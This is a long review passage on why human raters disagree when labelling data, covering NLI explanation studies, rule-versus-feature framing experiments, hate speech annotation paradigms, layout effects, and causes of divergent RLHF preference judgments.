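On 16 of the items, or about 13 percent, raters chose the same label for very different reasons. In one premise, a speaker is sick of winter because everything looks dead. The hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." One rater called this a contradiction because the speaker was talking about winter, not summer. Another called it a contradiction because somebody who hates winter for its dead plants probably loves summer. The first rater assumed that both texts had to be about the same season, and the second did not. If the speaker had given no reason for disliking winter, the first rater's argument would be unaffected,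 but the second's would lose its main support. The raters disagreed about the task, and the matching labels hide this only because of how the item is written.

The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a different reason. *LiTEx* (2025) sorts NLI explanations into eight types, such as relying on background knowledge or pointing out that the premise doesn't mention something. Of 1,002 sampled e-SNLI items, 613 (61.2 percent) had explanations of more than one type. That figure counts any difference in type, and e-SNLI's explanations came from people defending a label they had been given. A rater with two good reasons may also write down only one, so two raters can give different reasons without interpreting the task differently.

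*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the same eight types to LiveNLI and to VariErr, a second dataset in which raters explained their own labels, and compared four annotators in each. When all four LiveNLI annotators chose the same label, any two of their explanations had a 62 percent chance of being the same type. When the annotators split three ways, the chance was still 54 percent. In VariErr, the figures were 76 and 50 percent. In LiveNLI, then, knowing that raters agreed on a label tells you little about whether they reasoned alike.

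After correcting for chance, Hong and colleagues found that a shared type of reason predicted a shared label better than the reverse. This may be partly because of how the types are defined. An annotator who writes that the premise doesn't mention something will usually choose "neutral", but annotators can choose "neutral" for several reasons. The types can also separate nearly identical reasons. When a hypothesis gave the wrong telephone number for an official, one annotator wrote that the two numbers didn't match and another wrote that the official could be reached at a different number. The first explanation was classified as "logic conflict" and the second as "semantic".

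On one item, two annotators gave similar reasons for different labels. The premise is that an author began with some hunches about what can go wrong in managing an agency, and the hypothesis is that the hunches weren't realistic. One annotator chose "neutral" because the premise contains no information about whether they were realistic. Another chose "contradiction" because the premise contains no statement that they were unrealistic, apparently treating an unsupported claim as false. A third also chose "contradiction", reasoning that somebody who plans to write about a subject probably knows enough to have realistic hunches. If annotators were told that unsupported claims count as neutral, the second would have reason to change the label, but the third would not.

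Some of these differences persist across items. One LiveNLI annotator relied on inferences from background knowledge in 54 percent of explanations, compared with 16 to 26 percent for the other three. The same annotator chose "neutral" 26 percent of the time, while another chose it 52 percent of the time. The four had 115 items in common, so random slips are unlikely to account for these gaps. The annotators may disagree about how much outside knowledge the task allows, although some of the difference could come from how they write explanations.

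### When a photograph replaces the text

If raters disagree because the premise contains too little information, giving them more should reduce disagreement. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 225 NLI items whose premises were originally photo captions. Five people judged each hypothesis against the caption and later against the photograph, explaining their label each time. Disagreement fell on 63 items but rose on 85.

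One hypothesis was that a dog playing with a football was happy. Two people said this was true, because a dog at play is most likely happy, and three said it was neutral, because it's hard to tell whether a dog is happy. After seeing the photograph, each person kept their original label, so the split was still two to three. The instructions reserved "entailment" for hypotheses that were definitely true, so the two who accepted "most likely" were using a lower threshold than the one in the instructions. (Experiments that change the question put to raters can test such differences directly.)

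In another case, the photograph created a disagreement. The caption was "A man, a gun, and a dog", and all five people said it neither confirmed nor ruled out the hypothesis that a hunter was posing with his dog. After seeing the photograph, one said the hypothesis was true because the man was hunting. Two said it was false because he was shooting, not posing, and the other two stayed neutral. The photograph gave evidence about both whether the man was a hunter and whether he was posing, and people based their verdicts on different parts of the hypothesis.

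Riedler and colleagues then compared each person's two explanations on the 170 items where the pattern of disagreement had changed. This gave them 850 pairs:

| Label | Reason | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | 414 |
| Same | Similar | 234 |
| Same | Changed | 157 |
| Other combinations or unclear | | 45 |

In 40 percent of the 391 pairs where a person kept the same label and the researchers could compare the reasons, the person's reason changed. A second researcher checked 101 of the pairs and agreed with the first on 89 percent of them. The photograph gave people new facts to cite, so a different reason doesn't necessarily mean they had changed their standards.

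### Asking raters to judge the reasons

In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) used raters' reasons to separate mistakes from legitimate differences. They created the VariErr dataset, which appears to be the one that *From Ground Truth to Measurement* reanalysed. Its 500 items come from an earlier collection of items on which annotators had disagreed. Four annotators could give each item several labels, with a reason for each, and they wrote 1,933 explanations in total. In a second round, at least a month later, they judged their own and each other's explanations.

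Annotators accepted 88.6 percent of their own explanations, and at least two of the other three annotators accepted 82.8 percent. The researchers counted an item's label as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own reason for it. By that definition, 129 of the 878 labels (14.7 percent) were errors, counting each label once per item.

Krippendorff's alpha was 0.35 before the second round. It rose to 0.50 when the researchers kept only the explanations that the raters who wrote them still accepted, and to 0.69 when they kept only those that most peers accepted. The last figure is partly a product of the method, because dropping labels that most peers reject tends to leave labels that match. Even after this filtering, items had an average of 1.28 different labels each.

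The two checks can give four results, and only one of them points fairly clearly to a mistake:

| | Most peers accept the reason | Most peers reject the reason |
|---|---|---|
| **The author still accepts it** | A defensible reading, or a mistake they all share | A reading that others don't share, or a gap in the author's knowledge |
| **The author now rejects it** | A slip, or the author has adopted another reading | Probably a mistake |

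An item about newspaper inserts illustrates the bottom left cell. The premise is that the price might be as low as 5 or 6 cents each, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose "contradiction" because the premise gives a price of 5 or 6 cents, not $5. In the second round, this annotator rejected that reason, although two of the other three accepted it. All four also accepted the explanation that the premise gives only a lowest price and leaves the highest open. The annotator may have overlooked "as low as" the first time, or may have been persuaded by the other explanation to apply a stricter test. The procedure counts the original answer as an error either way.

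The top right cell contains 92 explanations for "neutral" that their authors accepted and most peers rejected. They make up 60 percent of the neutral explanations that failed at least one check. Their authors may have wanted more certainty before calling a hypothesis true or false. However, a person who lacks a relevant fact will also tend to stand by their answer, so self-validation can't rule out ignorance. Peers might notice it, but only if they know more. All four annotators came from computational linguistics, so they may have shared some assumptions.

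A rater who accepts a peer's reason may still interpret the task differently. Rater 3 could agree that Rater 1's reason for thinking Stephanopoulos has many followers makes sense, and still think the cause is what matters. To find out, you would have to ask Rater 3 which label the instructions call for.

The second round did provide information that the labels lacked. When the researchers ranked labels by how few peers accepted the reasons for them, 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels were errors. In an earlier collection, 100 people had labelled each item, and ranking labels by how few of those people chose them found 35 errors. A label's unpopularity is therefore a poor guide to whether the person who chose it made a mistake. Using reasons had a smaller advantage over ranking labels by how few of the four annotators had chosen them, which found 42 errors.

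The *ToxiREX* annotators sorted their own disagreements about what toxic comments implied, using 47 English comments. They had first set aside comments on which they disagreed about more basic questions, such as whether the comment was toxic at all. Most apparent disagreements on individual questions turned out to be errors or compatible answers. But the annotators' whole interpretations fully matched on only 4 percent of comments. Adding cases of error or compatible answers brought the total to 43 percent, and differences of perspective accounted for most of the rest.

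Annotators can read a task differently and still give compatible answers. One comment discussed an earthquake in Turkey and criticised President Erdoğan for abandoning secularism. Of its three annotators, one recorded that harm had come to Muslim Turks, and the other two recorded bad behaviour by Erdoğan or his government. Each accepted the others' answers as correct. But the instructions asked for the *main* toxic implication, so the annotators must have weighed the parts of the comment differently. The difference would matter to a moderation team that used those answers to decide which group a comment targets.

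### When the instructions cause the disagreement

Some disagreements come from the way raters have to give their answers. Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, studied how people interpret the connection between neighbouring sentences when no word such as "because" states it. Raters chose a connecting word from a list, and each word stood for a type of relation. The researchers examined 300 labels that three people had given to 100 passages, and assigned a cause to each label that matched neither of the others:

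| Result | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| Agreed with at least one other rater | 35% |
| Ambiguity in the passage | 31% |
| Difficulty of the task, such as complex sentences or missed cues | 15% |
| Error | 11% |
| Design of the task | 8% |

In a passage about voting on a report, the first sentence could reasonably be a condition for the second, but the connecting word for a condition sounded wrong there. Some raters may choose the word with the right meaning and others the word that sounds natural, and both would be following the instruction to pick a word that fits. Asking about meaning separately would remove this problem without anyone having to change their mind about the passage.

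The 8 percent does not estimate how much raters disagreed about the task, because the ambiguity category also includes raters who emphasised different parts of a passage or regularly preferred one type of relation, which could reflect different weights. In one passage, a man lowers a window in heavy rain and shows his annoyance at having no umbrella. One rater focused on the rain and chose "even though", while another considered the whole passage and chose a relation meaning that the events happened at the same time.

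The researchers inferred these causes without asking the raters. That calls for caution, because experts' guesses can differ from the reasons raters give. Linguists had analysed 110 of the LiveNLI items and proposed why people disagreed about them. When Jiang and colleagues assigned causes using the raters' own explanations, their results agreed only weakly with the linguists' (alpha = 0.30).

### Are the reasons invented afterwards?

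Raters usually choose a label first and explain it second, so the explanation may not describe how they decided. In an experiment Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. They talked about differences in the stockings instead.

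Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found something similar among people who compare AI responses. Fifty participants each judged 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the response they had rejected, presented it as their choice, and asked them to explain why they had preferred it. In 91 percent of the 200 swaps, the participant's explanation didn't mention that anything was wrong. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the "morning star", but after the swap praised the other response as specific and accurate, although it said Lucifer was a planet.

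This shows that people can give a convincing reason for a choice they never made, but not that they invent their reasons when nobody has deceived them. The swap was also easy to miss, because the texts were unfamiliar and participants could no longer see the two responses side by side. Some participants who didn't report a swap still described the response they had originally chosen when explaining their choice, so they had kept some trace of their real preference.

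Wu's result weakens self-validation as evidence of how a rater decided. If people will defend a reason for a choice they didn't make, a rater who still accepts an explanation a month later hasn't proved that it led to the label. This is a problem for any estimate of how often raters really apply different readings, but it matters less for finding gaps in instructions. Even if Rater 1 made up the argument about Stephanopoulos afterwards, the argument is sensible, and it shows that the instructions leave open whether the cause has to be right.

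Evidence also suggests that people know a good deal about how they choose. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films. Each option had nine attributes, such as size or the quality of the plot. Afterwards, participants stated how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these answers with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films. Earlier studies typically found correlations between 0.40 and 0.70, according to *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools.

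Participants might have inferred their weights from memories of their choices, as an outsider could. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed the choices to other people and paid them for accurate guesses about the weights. These observers did worse, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 when those people were excluded. People were less good at describing how they had combined the attributes. Only 35 to 47 percent identified the right method, compared with about 17 percent expected from guessing. Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the measured personal traits reliably predicted it.

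The setting was favourable to accurate self-reports because the researchers listed the attributes and told participants at the start to notice how they were choosing. An NLI rater who explains one label in a sentence has neither advantage, so these results don't directly support explanations like those in LiveNLI. They better support a different method, in which raters judge many items and then report how much weight they gave each criterion on a list. A developer could compare these reports with weights estimated from the verdicts, as in the lens model. The comparison would reveal, for example, a rater who claims to ignore length but consistently gives longer answers higher scores, even when their quality is the same.

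## Does changing the question change the verdict?

Verdicts often change when researchers keep the items the same but change the question. This lets researchers study how people read a task without relying on raters' accounts of their own reasoning. If two similar groups answer different questions about the same photographs and one finds far more violations, the photographs can't explain the gap. Carelessness can explain it only if one question makes people more careless than the other.

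### Features and violations

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, compared two questions that should have the same answer: whether an item breaks a rule, and whether it has any of the features the rule prohibits. They invented four codes with three features each, any one of which was enough for a violation.

| Code | An item breaks the code if it... |
|---|---|
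| Clothing at an office or school | shows a lot of skin; has text, graphics or images on it; includes short shorts or a short skirt |
| School meals | is high in sugar; contains a significant amount of fried food; has less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
| Dogs in an apartment building | is large; is not well groomed; appears aggressive |
| Comments on a forum | is negative about race, religion or another sensitive characteristic; is threatening; uses obscene language |

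For each code, the researchers chose 2,000 photographs or comments in which at least one feature was arguably present. Crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk then judged them in one of two conditions. In the descriptive condition, workers shown a dog, for example, reported whether it was large, whether it was well groomed and whether it appeared aggressive. They knew nothing about a pet code, and the researchers recorded a violation if they reported any prohibited feature. In the normative condition, workers read the code, decided whether the dog violated it, and then marked the features that justified their decision. Twenty people judged each item in each condition, and nobody took part in both conditions for the same code.

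In all four settings, people found fewer violations when they answered the rule question. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. A 20-point gap can change the majority label. If 12 out of 20 raters report that a dog is large but only 8 say that it breaks the code, the label changes from "violation" to "no violation".

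The average difference per item, ignoring direction, ranged from about 10 points for clothing and comments to 20 for meals and dogs. Some of that is chance, since two groups of 20 answering the same question about an item that splits people evenly would differ by about 12 points on average. The consistent direction of the gap is better evidence that the question mattered.

The researchers also tested each item separately. The two conditions differed significantly on 3.5 percent of comments and 37.8 percent of meals, with the other two settings in between. A test at the usual 5 percent level can flag up to 5 percent of items when nothing has changed, so the figure for comments is not by itself evidence of an effect. But with only 20 raters per condition for each item, the test would miss many modest shifts. The gaps were mostly larger on contentious items, which the researchers defined as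 those with at least 20 percent disagreement in the descriptive condition. The verdicts differed significantly for 63 percent of contentious meals.

### Why the rule question produced fewer violations

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people gave the benefit of the doubt because a mistaken finding of violation, unlike a mistaken description, could harm somebody. Fleisig and colleagues similarly interpret the result as a sign that annotators consider consequences such as penalising a person for breaking a dress code.

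A little decision theory shows how this could work. Suppose a rater is 60 percent confident that a dog counts as large. Let p be that confidence, a the cost of wrongly answering yes, and b the cost of wrongly answering no. Answering yes has the lower expected cost when

p × b > (1 − p) × a, which means p > a / (a + b)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the rater needs more than 50 percent confidence and reports that the dog is large. If a false accusation is three times as bad as a missed violation, the rater needs more than 75 percent and finds no violation. The rater sees the same dog in both cases but applies a different threshold, so the difference is in the task.

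The rule question might also add a criterion. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025), which compares people with language models, reports that judgments of violation depend on a rule's purpose as well as its text. A rater might therefore see that a meal contains fried food but excuse it because the meal as a whole is healthy. A higher threshold should mainly affect borderline cases, but an appeal to purpose could also excuse clear ones. The larger gaps on contentious items fit the threshold explanation somewhat better but don't rule out an added criterion.

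Several checks addressed other explanations:

| Possible explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw the rule knew more about the setting | Tell people in the descriptive condition about the setting | The gap remained |
| The word "violation" affects answers | Ask about compliance instead | No significant difference |
| Giving the verdict first affects it | Ask about the features first | No significant difference |
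| The groups differed in age or gender | Control for both | The gap remained |
| A false accusation seems more costly | None | Untested |
| People consider the rule's purpose | None | Untested |

For the first check, a third group answered the feature questions after learning, for example, that the aim was to find clothes suitable for an office or school, or meals that were "healthy and wholesome". Their answers still differed significantly from answers to the rule question in every setting. For meals and dogs, the added context made no significant difference to the descriptive answers. For comments, the share of items that differed significantly from the rule condition rose with the added context, from about 4 to 10 percent.

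The checks on wording and order used only a subsample of the items, so they could have missed small effects, but they make it unlikely that wording or order explains a gap of 15 or 20 points. In *Study*, an MIT News article about the experiment, Balagopalan acknowledged that the team had not explicitly tested why the gap occurs.

Simple mistakes could also produce some of the gap. In the descriptive condition, a yes to any one of three features counted as a violation. If people wrongly reported each feature 5 percent of the time, about 14 percent of them would report a violation in an item that had none (1 − 0.95³). People answering the rule question had only one chance to make that mistake. But people also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often in the rule condition, and that comparison doesn't combine answers. This evidence is limited too, because people in the rule condition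 marked features to justify a verdict. Someone who had already decided that a meal broke the rule because it was fried had little reason to add that it was sugary.

### What models learned from the two sets of labels

The researchers trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels, then tested them on new items against people's answers to the rule question. Classifiers trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and more often predicted violations that people had not found. Accuracy fell about as much as it did when 20 to 40 percent label noise was added or 50 to 95 percent of the training data was removed. For comments, switching a small language model from descriptive labels to rule verdicts improved accuracy by about 5.5 percent, while keeping the descriptive labels and using a larger model improved it by only 2.1 percent. However, results for comments varied considerably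 between training runs.

"Accurate" here means close to the verdicts people give when they answer the rule question, which makes sense for a system meant to reproduce those verdicts. But a school that wanted to flag every meal with a significant amount of fried food, however borderline, might prefer the descriptive labels. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether it is better to establish the facts first and apply the rule mechanically, or to reach a verdict and then justify it.

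Researchers still use the mechanical approach to deal with disputed labels. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), three readers disagreed about the boundaries between labels for court rulings, among other texts. The researchers replaced each label with factual questions, such as whether the ruling itself identifies a lawyer's statement as wrong, and derived the label from the answers. Two annotators using the new questions still had four disagreements about the rulings, which a third reader settled. This procedure makes it easier to check how a label was reached. But Balagopalan's results suggest that the derived label may differ from the one people would have chosen directly, even when everybody answers the factual questions carefully.

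### Personal opinion or a shared definition

A question can also leave people unsure whose standard to apply. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of collecting labels. In the descriptive paradigm, annotators give their own beliefs, as they would in a survey, while in the prescriptive paradigm they all apply one belief set out in the guidelines. A researcher studying what different people find hateful needs the first, and a company training a model to enforce its content policy needs the second.

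The choice of paradigm changes what a disagreement means. Under the prescriptive paradigm, it means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate. Under the descriptive paradigm, it may be what the researcher wanted to find, or it may be a mistake. Some datasets don't clearly follow either paradigm. One set of instructions for labelling hate speech gave annotators 11 detailed criteria, but one of them was whether a post used a "problematic" hashtag, which annotators would have had to judge for themselves.

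Röttger and colleagues tested the contrast on 200 Twitter posts. They randomly assigned 60 crowd workers to three groups of 20, and everybody labelled every post as hateful or not. The groups received different instructions:

| Group | Question | Guidance | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | Ignore what others might think | 73.9% | 0.20 |
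| Prescriptive | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Ignore personal feelings; detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa, like Cohen's, corrects for chance agreement, but it works with more than two raters. The control group's definition required a post to be abusive and to target a protected group or its members for belonging to it. People in the control group had to decide for themselves what was abusive, and they agreed with each other no more than the people who gave their personal opinions. The two groups also tended to disagree about the same posts. Asking people about "criteria" evidently did little to give them a shared standard until they had detailed guidelines. A later comparison on 400 tweets, *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024), also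 found higher agreement when annotators had specific criteria.

Disagreement fell from 27.5 percent in the control group to 6.3 percent with detailed guidelines. A longer document would be unlikely to fix inattention, so much of the original disagreement was probably about the task. Some may have come from missing knowledge, since guidelines can also explain unfamiliar terms. The size of the fall won't apply to ordinary data, because Röttger and colleagues used only posts on which earlier annotators had split two to one. Higher agreement also doesn't show that the guidelines drew the line between labels in the right place.

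Balagopalan and colleagues classify both of Röttger's paradigms as descriptive, but they use the word differently. Röttger and colleagues call a question descriptive if it invites a personal standard, whereas Balagopalan and colleagues call it descriptive if it asks what an item is like, whoever sets the standard. "Is this hateful to you?" and "Does this meet our definition of hate speech?" both ask people to describe a post, not to judge whether it violates a content policy. This distinction is a little artificial here, because people know that platforms often ban hate speech, and some may have answered the second question as if they were deciding whether to remove the post.

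People can also say what they personally think should happen to a comment, and this often differs from how they describe it. In *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026), respondents rated the toxicity of online comments and decided what should happen to them. About 29 percent of ratings were "moderately toxic" or worse, but only 15 percent of decisions were to remove the comment, while 57 percent were to allow it and the rest depended on context. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), 30 percent of participants would never have removed a comment from a platform, though a tenth of those people had rated at least one comment "extremely toxic". Someone can consistently think that a comment is vile and that it should stay up, so a developer who assumes people want every toxic comment removed would get many of their decisions wrong.

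### When the question stays nearly the same

Even the layout of a labelling task can affect the results. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 crowd workers to five layouts for labelling the same 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Everybody received the same definitions. Workers who saw both labels on one screen marked 26.8 percent of tweets as hate speech. Those who checked all their tweets for hate speech before going through them again for offensive language marked 33.5 percent. The share of tweets marked as offensive ranged from 51.6 to 59.0 percent across the layouts.

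It's hard to know whether these changes reflect different readings of the task. Seeing "offensive language" beside "hate speech" may lead people to reserve "hate speech" for worse cases, which would change their threshold. People may also tick fewer boxes to save effort, and those who label the same tweets twice may get tired. The differences are about as large as Balagopalan's gaps for clothing and comments. Her two conditions also had different layouts, which could account for part of those smaller gaps. The gaps for meals and dogs were at least twice as large.

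Language models are sensitive to layout too. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label the same tweets under 12 designs, which varied the order of the questions, whether tweets appeared singly or in groups of six, and whether the model also had to state its confidence. A model's labels matched closely when it repeated the same design (median kappa 0.91) but less so when the design changed (0.76), so random variation between runs can't explain most of the change in labels. The share of tweets with a given label also varied more across designs for the models (standard deviation of about 5.6 percentage points) than it had across layouts for people (about 3 points). Asking for confidence raised the share marked offensive by an average of 2.3 points. A developer who replaces human raters with a judge model still has to check whether the verdicts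 depend on how the question is set up.

Changing a few words has had weaker effects on comparisons, the kind of judgment used in RLHF. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, 2025) taught people the scoring system of a simple driving game, then showed them pairs of short routes. In one route, the vehicle might collect coins while driving away from its destination. In the other, it might ignore the coins and head straight there. The first route can have the higher score so far even though the second is the better decision.

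Rewording a question doesn't guarantee that people will read it as the developer intended. In one game, one group was asked to choose the path they preferred, another the path with "better immediate outcomes", and a third the path that reflected "better decision-making". Compared with the first group, the second group's choices were slightly but significantly closer to the points earned along each route. The third group's choices moved slightly towards better decisions, but not significantly. Each group had only nine people. In a version of the game with an element of chance, none of the intended effects was significant, and one question significantly moved choices towards a standard it was not meant to encourage. Training people to use a particular standard in the original game had much clearer effects.

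### What changing the question can establish

If 12 people in 20 say that a dog is large but only 8 in a similar group say that it breaks a rule against large dogs, the label "violation" depends on the question as well as the dog. This result makes it more plausible that two raters given the same vague question will read it differently, though it doesn't prove that they do or identify which individuals would have answered differently. Asked to "flag unacceptable comments", Ruth may decide whether each comment deserves removal while Omar looks for prohibited words. A developer could check by asking both moderators each question separately, as with the ten comments that Ruth kept.

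Balagopalan's experiment differs from that situation. Its participants were crowd workers judging simple, invented rules, with no real pet owner or other person to penalise. The researchers chose rules that didn't involve intent or specialist knowledge, and participants had to answer yes or no even if they found both answers reasonable. The researchers also recruited for the conditions in successive batches instead of randomly assigning each person, although their checks found that demographic differences did not explain the result. They want to repeat the study with experts such as doctors and lawyers, who may have learned more stable thresholds.

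The leniency may not apply to every rule either. If raters raise their threshold because false accusations do harm, they should lower it when missed violations do more. For a moderator checking posts for credible threats of violence, missing a threat might be three times as bad as flagging a harmless post. The formula then gives a threshold of 25 percent, so asking whether a post breaks the rule should produce more positive answers than asking whether it contains a threat.

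## How much disagreement in RLHF preference data is about the task?

Nobody has directly measured how much of the disagreement is about the task. Raters often disagree about which of two AI responses is better, and most of the visible causes concern what makes a response good, such as its length, its format or whether it should have refused. But raters also change their minds when they see the same pair again, which could produce many of the same disagreements.

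### How often raters choose opposite responses

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets made up mostly of real users' requests to chatbots. Earlier releases had combined the raters' judgments, so the researchers used the individual ones.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of responses | about 10,000 | about 12,000 |
| Raters per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
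| What raters did | Chose the better response or a tie, and marked the preference as slight or significant | Scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness |
| Weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |
| Diverging pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with significant preferences on both sides | 11% | 15% |

Weighted kappa counts large differences more heavily than small ones. HelpSteer2's raters scored responses but never chose between them, so the researchers worked out preferences from the scores. They counted a one-point gap as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

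A pair was "diverging" if raters preferred different responses and at least one had a significant preference. If three raters slightly preferred one response and the fourth slightly preferred the other, the pair didn't count as diverging. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the datasets used different questions and different numbers of raters.

Experts disagree too. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4 percent of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8 percent of pairs. Agreement corrected for chance (kappa) was 0.503 for law and regulation but 0.348 for the arts. Lawyers may share more criteria than art critics do, or legal mistakes may be easier to check. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*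 (2026) attributes disagreement among mental health experts to different clinical philosophies, and averaging their scores can't resolve that disagreement.

### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues developed a list of causes from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of them then labelled 50 more pairs from each to see whether they agreed. Their four groups correspond roughly to different readings of the request, different weights on style, different norms about refusing, and errors:

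| Group | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading of the request | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | The model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| | One kind of refusal or another | 20% | 0% |
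| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

One underspecified prompt was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One response described itself as a robust and scalable server, and the other showed a command prompt and waited for input. A rater who thinks the user wants to practise database commands will prefer the second, while one who thinks the user wants a character to talk to may prefer the first. Verbosity is a simpler source of disagreement. When a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, raters had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one.

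The shares add up to 161 percent for MultiPref and 162 percent for HelpSteer2 because disagreement over a pair could have several causes. For example, a longer response often has more headings too, so adding the style rows together would overstate how many pairs involve style. The refusal rows probably also overlap heavily, since the first two give the reason for a refusal and the other two describe what raters were comparing it with.

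The shares are also uncertain. When the three researchers labelled the same pairs, their agreement on the exact set of causes had a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, so a different team might have produced noticeably different shares. The samples are small enough that a gap of a few points could be chance.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not from raters' mistakes. Their categories can't fully support this, because none covers a rater who misread a response or clicked the wrong button. The "errors" in the table are errors in the AI's responses. Nearly any two responses differ in length or layout, so a careless choice between them could easily look like a disagreement about verbosity. A comparison with pairs on which raters agreed would help, because length would be a doubtful explanation if the diverging pairs didn't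 differ more in length.

### Causes that could belong in another group

Errors in a response can lead to either kind of disagreement. One HelpSteer2 prompt asked for an algorithm to find a generator, a concept from number theory, and a response recommended the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. A rater may prefer that response because they don't know what the sieve does. Two raters who both notice a mistake may also give it different weights.

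The same is true of refusals based on a model's capabilities. One user typed "Three x 9 minus s3v3n EQ-uals" (the answer is 20). One response said the expression was impossible to evaluate, and the other tried to interpret it. A rater who preferred the first response may think a model should decline garbled requests, or may not have worked out what the user was asking.

Norms about refusal seem to differ between groups of raters. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to find features that distinguish the responses in a pair, then estimated how each feature affected raters' choices, controlling for length. In the HH-RLHF dataset, responses that went along with violent or illegal requests won 14 percentage points less often. In data from the public website Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 percentage points. The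 prompts, instructions and raters all differed between the datasets, so the contrast doesn't show that two people would disagree about the same refusal.

A rater who appears to prefer short answers could instead have made a mistake by skipping part of the long one. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how raters read pairs of responses and did not find more disagreement when they read less of a response. Disagreement was higher when they took longer paths through the text or went back over it, which might be a sign of low confidence.

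Disagreements over underspecified prompts are harder to classify. Two raters may share the standard "do what the user wants" and disagree only about what this user wanted. This resembles a disagreement about the answer because asking the user would settle it, although neither rater has made a mistake. But the user is rarely available, so the raters judge the responses against different requests.

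Whether a difference in taste counts as disagreement about the task depends on what the developer asked for. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a preference dataset whose instructions told raters to "rely solely on your own opinion and personal preferences". A rater who likes lists and a rater who hates them can both follow that instruction. If a developer instead asks which response is more helpful to a typical user, the same split means that the question doesn't fully specify the task.

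### Adding context to the request

If raters disagree because a request is vague, telling them more about the user should reduce the disagreement. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) suggests that for many, perhaps most, preference questions, some piece of context could reverse the judgment. For example, the right answer to "Is coffee good for you?" may depend on whether the person asking has high blood pressure.

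Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, tested this by adding made-up details to vague requests. They took 3,580 queries from five benchmarks and kept the 1,881 that three language models all classified as needing more context. The models generated follow-up questions, such as what a traveller's budget is, and the researchers chose one answer to each. For each of three pairs of chatbots, people compared responses to 100 queries under three conditions. Three people judged each comparison.

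| Chatbots compared | No context | Context for raters only | Context for raters and chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.3% | 74.0% | 74.3% |

Agreement rose in all six comparisons with the first column, but only the largest gain, 8.7 points for Claude and Llama, was statistically significant. The middle column is the better test of the raters because they judged the same responses with and without context. Its gains ranged from 2.7 to 5.3 points.

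The percentages also include agreement by chance, because they measure how many judgments matched the majority's choice, and two out of three people will often make the same choice by luck. Three people choosing at random would score 75 percent if they never chose a tie, and 63 percent if they chose each response and the tie equally often. So the people in this experiment may have agreed little more than chance would predict, even with context.

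Five judge models made the same comparisons. When only the judges received the context, their agreement rose by 7.8 to 10.6 points, and all three gains were significant. Context also changed their verdicts more than it changed people's. GPT-4o's win rate against Gemini rose from 39 to 54 percent among judge models but only from 40 to 41 percent among people. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that judge models may focus on whether each response meets the stated constraints.

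People with context also gave fewer reasons based on surface features such as style and length, which suggests that some people had been relying on style because they had little else to go on. But people with context also had to check whether each response met each of the user's constraints before choosing one. The added information may have helped, or the checklist may have made everyone consider the same criteria.

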